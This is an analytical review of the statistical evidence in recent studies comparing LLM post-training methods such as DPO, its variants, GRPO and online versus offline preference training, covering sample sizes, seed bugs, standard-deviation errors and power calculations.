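Each figure comes from 200 prompts, a number Spangher and colleagues chose to give 80% power. That sample size is right for distinguishing a 60% win rate from 50%. Ranking two algorithms is harder because both win rates are uncertain. GRPO's 6-point lead over DPO on summaries is within the margin of error, which is about 9 points if the two sets of verdicts are treated as independent. Its 17-point lead over PPO is well outside the margin, so the difference between those two trained models is real.

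The abstract lists IPO and best-of-N cloning among the "consistently top-performing" algorithms. On the second task, however, IPO's 51% is indistinguishable from no improvement, and best-of-N cloning scored one point below PPO.

Spangher and colleagues report that their judge is 70% accurate. If its mistakes were random, even a model that always gave the better answer would win only 70% of the time, and an observed win rate of 69% would mean a true rate of about 98%. A true rate that high is implausible for four different algorithms. The judge may be more accurate on these answers than on the ones used to test it. It may also share biases with the other Gemma model that supplied the training reward, in which case some of the measured improvement is an artefact.

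### Twenty loss functions with five seeds each

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares DPO with 19 of its variants, training a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters five times with each method in a single codebase, OXRL. It measures accuracy on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at the training problems and involved no human judgements, so the results may not carry over to human feedback.

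Li compared each variant with DPO using Welch's t-test and divided the 5% significance threshold by 19. No variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO and that changes to the loss function are worth about 1 point. Gorbatovski and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their tuned comparison.

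The absence of winners is weaker evidence against the variants than it may seem. ORPO led DPO by 4.12 points with p = 0.013, above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. The uncorrected 95% interval for its lead runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. Luck probably accounts for part of the lead, since ORPO was the best of 19 variants. If all the variants were equal and the tests independent, the smallest of 19 p-values would be this low about 23% of the time. Still, the data are compatible with an improvement that many developers would want.

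Li writes that five seeds give 80% power to detect a difference of 1 point. The spreads in the same table contradict this. DPO's standard deviation was 2.27 points. If a rival varied as much, five runs of each would detect a true 1-point difference only about one time in ten, even without the correction. These are the smallest gaps that such a design could detect with 80% power:

| Threshold | Normal approximation | t-test |
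|---|---|---|
| 5%, one comparison | 4.0 points | 4.6 points |
| 0.26%, corrected for 19 comparisons | 5.5 points | 7.7 points |

If ORPO's true lead were the observed 4.12 points, the corrected test would detect it about one time in five. Detecting a 1-point difference in a single planned comparison would take about 82 runs of each method, or 164 in total. At this model size, those runs would cost about $150 plus evaluation, based on Li's 100 runs, which took 30 GPU-hours at roughly $3 an hour.

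The same table also suggests that the loss functions do differ. SimPO and AlphaPO scored far below the rest. Without them, the averages of the remaining 18 methods have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, while variation between runs alone would produce about 1.1. An analysis of variance, which compares these two quantities, gives F = 5.1 (p < 0.001). DPO sits near the middle of the group, which makes it hard to show that any one method is better than DPO.

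SimPO may also have done poorly because of its settings. Li did not tune the variants and meant to use their published defaults, but lists a $\beta$ of 0.1 for SimPO, far below the range its developers searched.

### One data order for every seed

These calculations all assume that the five seeds produced five different runs, which is doubtful for some of the variants. After most of the experiments were done, Li discovered that changing the seed often changed nothing. In a separate comparison, DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds.

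The fault was in how OXRL's code used DistributedSampler, the part of the PyTorch library that shuffles training data and divides it among processors. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data.distributed* sets the sampler's default seed to 0. All processors need the same seed so that they shuffle the data the same way. OXRL never passed its own seed to the sampler, so every run saw the examples in the same order. Every run also started from the same pretrained weights. No other source of randomness remained, so the three "runs" were identical.

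If training runs with different seeds produce identical models, the standard deviation of their scores is zero, and any gap between two methods looks infinitely significant. Comparing the saved weights of two runs reveals the problem in minutes. Matching overall scores are a warning sign but not proof. In *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark on reasoning about physical events, two SimPO runs both scored 57.2% overall but scored 57.0% and 55.0% on questions with four events, so the runs were different.

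Li corrected the code and retrained some of the models. This is what the fault means for each part of the study:

| Part of the study | After the correction | Evidence behind each score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Not retrained | One distinct run; two for IPO |
| 1.5 billion, five main methods | Three new seeds each | Three distinct runs |
| 1.5 billion, DPO and 19 variants | No retraining reported | Unclear for 12 of the 20 |
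| 3 billion | Partly retrained | Two runs for DPO, one for the others |
| 7 billion | Not retrained | One distinct run |

The most awkward uncertainty concerns the 20 loss functions. For 12 of them, which the paper does not identify, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds. Li attributes this to the sampler. But all 20 have a spread in accuracy of at least 0.6 points, and identical models that always choose the most probable word should get identical scores. Either the logged losses do not reflect the final models, or the spread comes from the evaluation. If it comes from the evaluation, the standard deviations used to calculate the p-values do not measure training variation, which undermines both Li's null result and the analysis of variance above.

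The retrained 1.5-billion-parameter models are the most trustworthy part of the study:

| Method | Before the fix | Three new seeds | Mean | Printed spread | Sample standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 | 54.36 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 | 52.24 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 | 51.15 | 1.77 | 2.17 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | 49.08 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
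| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 | 38.67 | 1.78 | 2.18 |

KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad. All five original scores are higher than the new means, SimPO's by almost 5 points. The original runs all used the same data order, which may have raised their scores by chance.

The printed spreads are too small because their formula divides the sum of squared distances from the mean by the number of runs, $n$, instead of $n-1$. This understates the standard deviation by 18% with three runs and by 29% with two. On the 3-billion-parameter model, DPO's two runs scored 16.45 and 12.43. Li gives a spread of 2.01, but the sample standard deviation is 2.84. The error affects only the tables of retrained models. The p-values for the 19 variants and the spread printed for SGRPO, the study's main online method, match the correct formula.

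Li suggests from the 3-billion-parameter figure that larger models may be less stable to train, but two runs can't show that. DPO's standard deviation on the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 2.27 in the larger experiment and 0.75 with the new seeds, a threefold difference with the same method and model size.

The new seeds also weaken the claim that loss functions hardly matter. Before the fix, DPO, IPO and KTO were within 1.2 points of each other, in line with Li's estimate of about 1 point. Afterwards the spread was 3.2 points, with IPO highest and DPO lowest (95% interval for the difference about 1.5 to 4.8, p ≈ 0.01). The difference would not be significant after correcting for 19 comparisons, but IPO also led by 2.6 points in the larger experiment, so it is reasonable to test it again with an adequate sample size.

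### Rankings at different model sizes

Li's other main finding is that the methods' ranking changes with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT came first and SimPO last. At 7 billion, the order was reversed for nine of the ten pairs of methods, with SimPO first and SFT last.

| Method | 1.5 billion | 7 billion, strict scoring | 7 billion, lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
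| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

The scores at 7 billion parameters come from the uncorrected code, so each represents one run. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO is also within the sampling error of the test questions, which is up to 2.7 points at 95% confidence. SimPO ranks first under strict scoring, which accepts an answer only in the expected format, but fourth under lenient scoring, which accepts the right number anywhere in the response.

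The evidence for SimPO's recovery on the larger model is stronger than the evidence for its first place. SimPO trailed DPO by 10 points on the smaller model and was between 4 points behind and 2 points ahead on the larger one. Luck in a single pair of runs could explain the smaller change, from 10 points behind to 4, only if the standard deviation between runs were above 2 points, which is possible. Explaining the change under strict scoring would require a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. *CaveBench* also reports good results for SimPO on a larger model. With nine billion parameters and two seeds per method, SimPO scored 57.2 both times, while KTO scored 47.8 and 50.3. Two runs per method are too few for Welch's test to confirm even a gap of this size (p ≈ 0.10).

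The 7-billion-parameter models differed from the smaller models in the main comparison in training technique as well as size. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, while the smaller models had all their weights trained. To separate the two effects, Li tried both techniques at 3 billion parameters and got nearly the same scores. That test had one or two runs per cell, and it used strict scoring on a model that rarely followed the format. Before training, the model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under lenient scoring.

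On MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems, the five methods scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, each with a standard error of 0.6 points. These differences are too small to support the reported change in the methods' order.

### Online and offline training

Some differences between methods are large enough to be detected despite these statistical problems. The clearest candidate is the advantage of online training, in which the model learns from judgements of its own latest answers. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) acknowledges several studies that suggest this advantage, although it develops offline methods itself.

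In the experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO beat offline DPO by 12 to 30 points, depending on the benchmark and judge. If each score comes from one training run, luck would explain the smallest gap only if the standard deviation between runs were at least 4.4 points, and the largest only if it were at least 10.8. The two semi-online models and GRPO also beat offline DPO on every benchmark with every judge, but this adds less support than three independent comparisons would, because one unlucky offline run would lose to all of them. A separate set of models trained on mathematics provides better support. Offline DPO again came last of the five trained models, scoring 53.7% on the Math500 benchmark compared with 58.7% for online DPO.

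The mathematics results list standard errors over "50 random seeds". These seeds are 50 sampled answers to each problem, so the errors leave out variation between training runs. The listed errors, 0.4 to 0.6 points, are also too large to be standard errors of a 50-answer average, because sampling could give such an average a standard error of at most 0.16 points on the test set of 1,980 problems. They are probably standard deviations between single passes through the test, or standard errors across problems.

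Li's experiment includes three runs of each method. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SGRPO, a form of GRPO, scored 57.47, 57.92 and 58.61, while DPO with the corrected code averaged 49.08. SGRPO's lead is 8.9 points, with a 95% interval from 7.4 to 10.5, which is large enough that three runs per method are sufficient to establish it.

The cause of the gap is less clear, because SGRPO generated four answers per problem, learned from rewards instead of preference pairs, and used about eight times as much computing time as DPO. The result supports only this online method in this setting, because two other online methods in the study did worse than DPO at this size, and SGRPO was slightly behind DPO on the smallest model.

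*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) isolates the question better by comparing online and offline DPO at equal label budgets, with five seeds for each. Its models predict a protein's structure, and again a program rather than a person scores the predictions. With 100 scored predictions, the two versions were about equal. With 500, online DPO was well ahead, and with 1,000 it reached an average of 0.71 on a scale of structural similarity, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. A study that tested only the smallest budget would have found no difference. The experiment covers a single protein, so the gap could appear at a quite different budget elsewhere.

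Despite their advantage, online methods are harder to use with human feedback because they need judgements of answers that the model produces only during training, whereas offline DPO can reuse a public dataset. To compare the two fairly, researchers have to count those extra labels and state who or what supplied them.

### Choosing which answers to label

Online training needs new labels, so researchers have tried to reduce the number needed by labeling only the most informative answers. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one such method with random selection, using the same number of labels for each. The method first picks the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, then the pairs of answers whose implied rewards differ most. The experiments used four models of up to seven billion parameters, with reward models or GPT-5 models in place of human raters.

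Active selection gave no consistent gain in win rate over random selection, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did worse than random selection when GPT-5-mini was the judge. These results don't prove that the two methods are equally good, because Oh and colleagues set no equivalence margin, but a method that takes so much longer needs a clear benefit.

The experiments also show why win rate shouldn't be the only measure of a model. When a small reward model, DeBERTa, both labeled the training data and judged the outputs, some models won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting point but lost over 10 points of accuracy on standard benchmarks.

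One possible benefit of active selection is that fewer training runs collapse. With a safety reward model called Beaver as the judge, Gemma-2B models trained with random selection lost an average of 9.55 points on the standard benchmarks (standard deviation 15.90), while those trained with active selection gained 0.06 (standard deviation 0.36). Oh and colleagues explain that some of the random-selection runs collapsed. One run losing 28 points and two losing almost nothing would produce about the same average and spread.

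They suggest that active selection prevents such collapses. But with three runs of each method, the 9.6-point difference would have a standard error of about 9 points, and one collapse in three runs against none in three is weak evidence that the failure rates differ. The same pattern appeared with DeBERTa as judge, which makes the idea worth testing. If random selection collapses in a third of runs and active selection never does, detecting the difference with 80% power would take roughly 20 to 25 runs of each.
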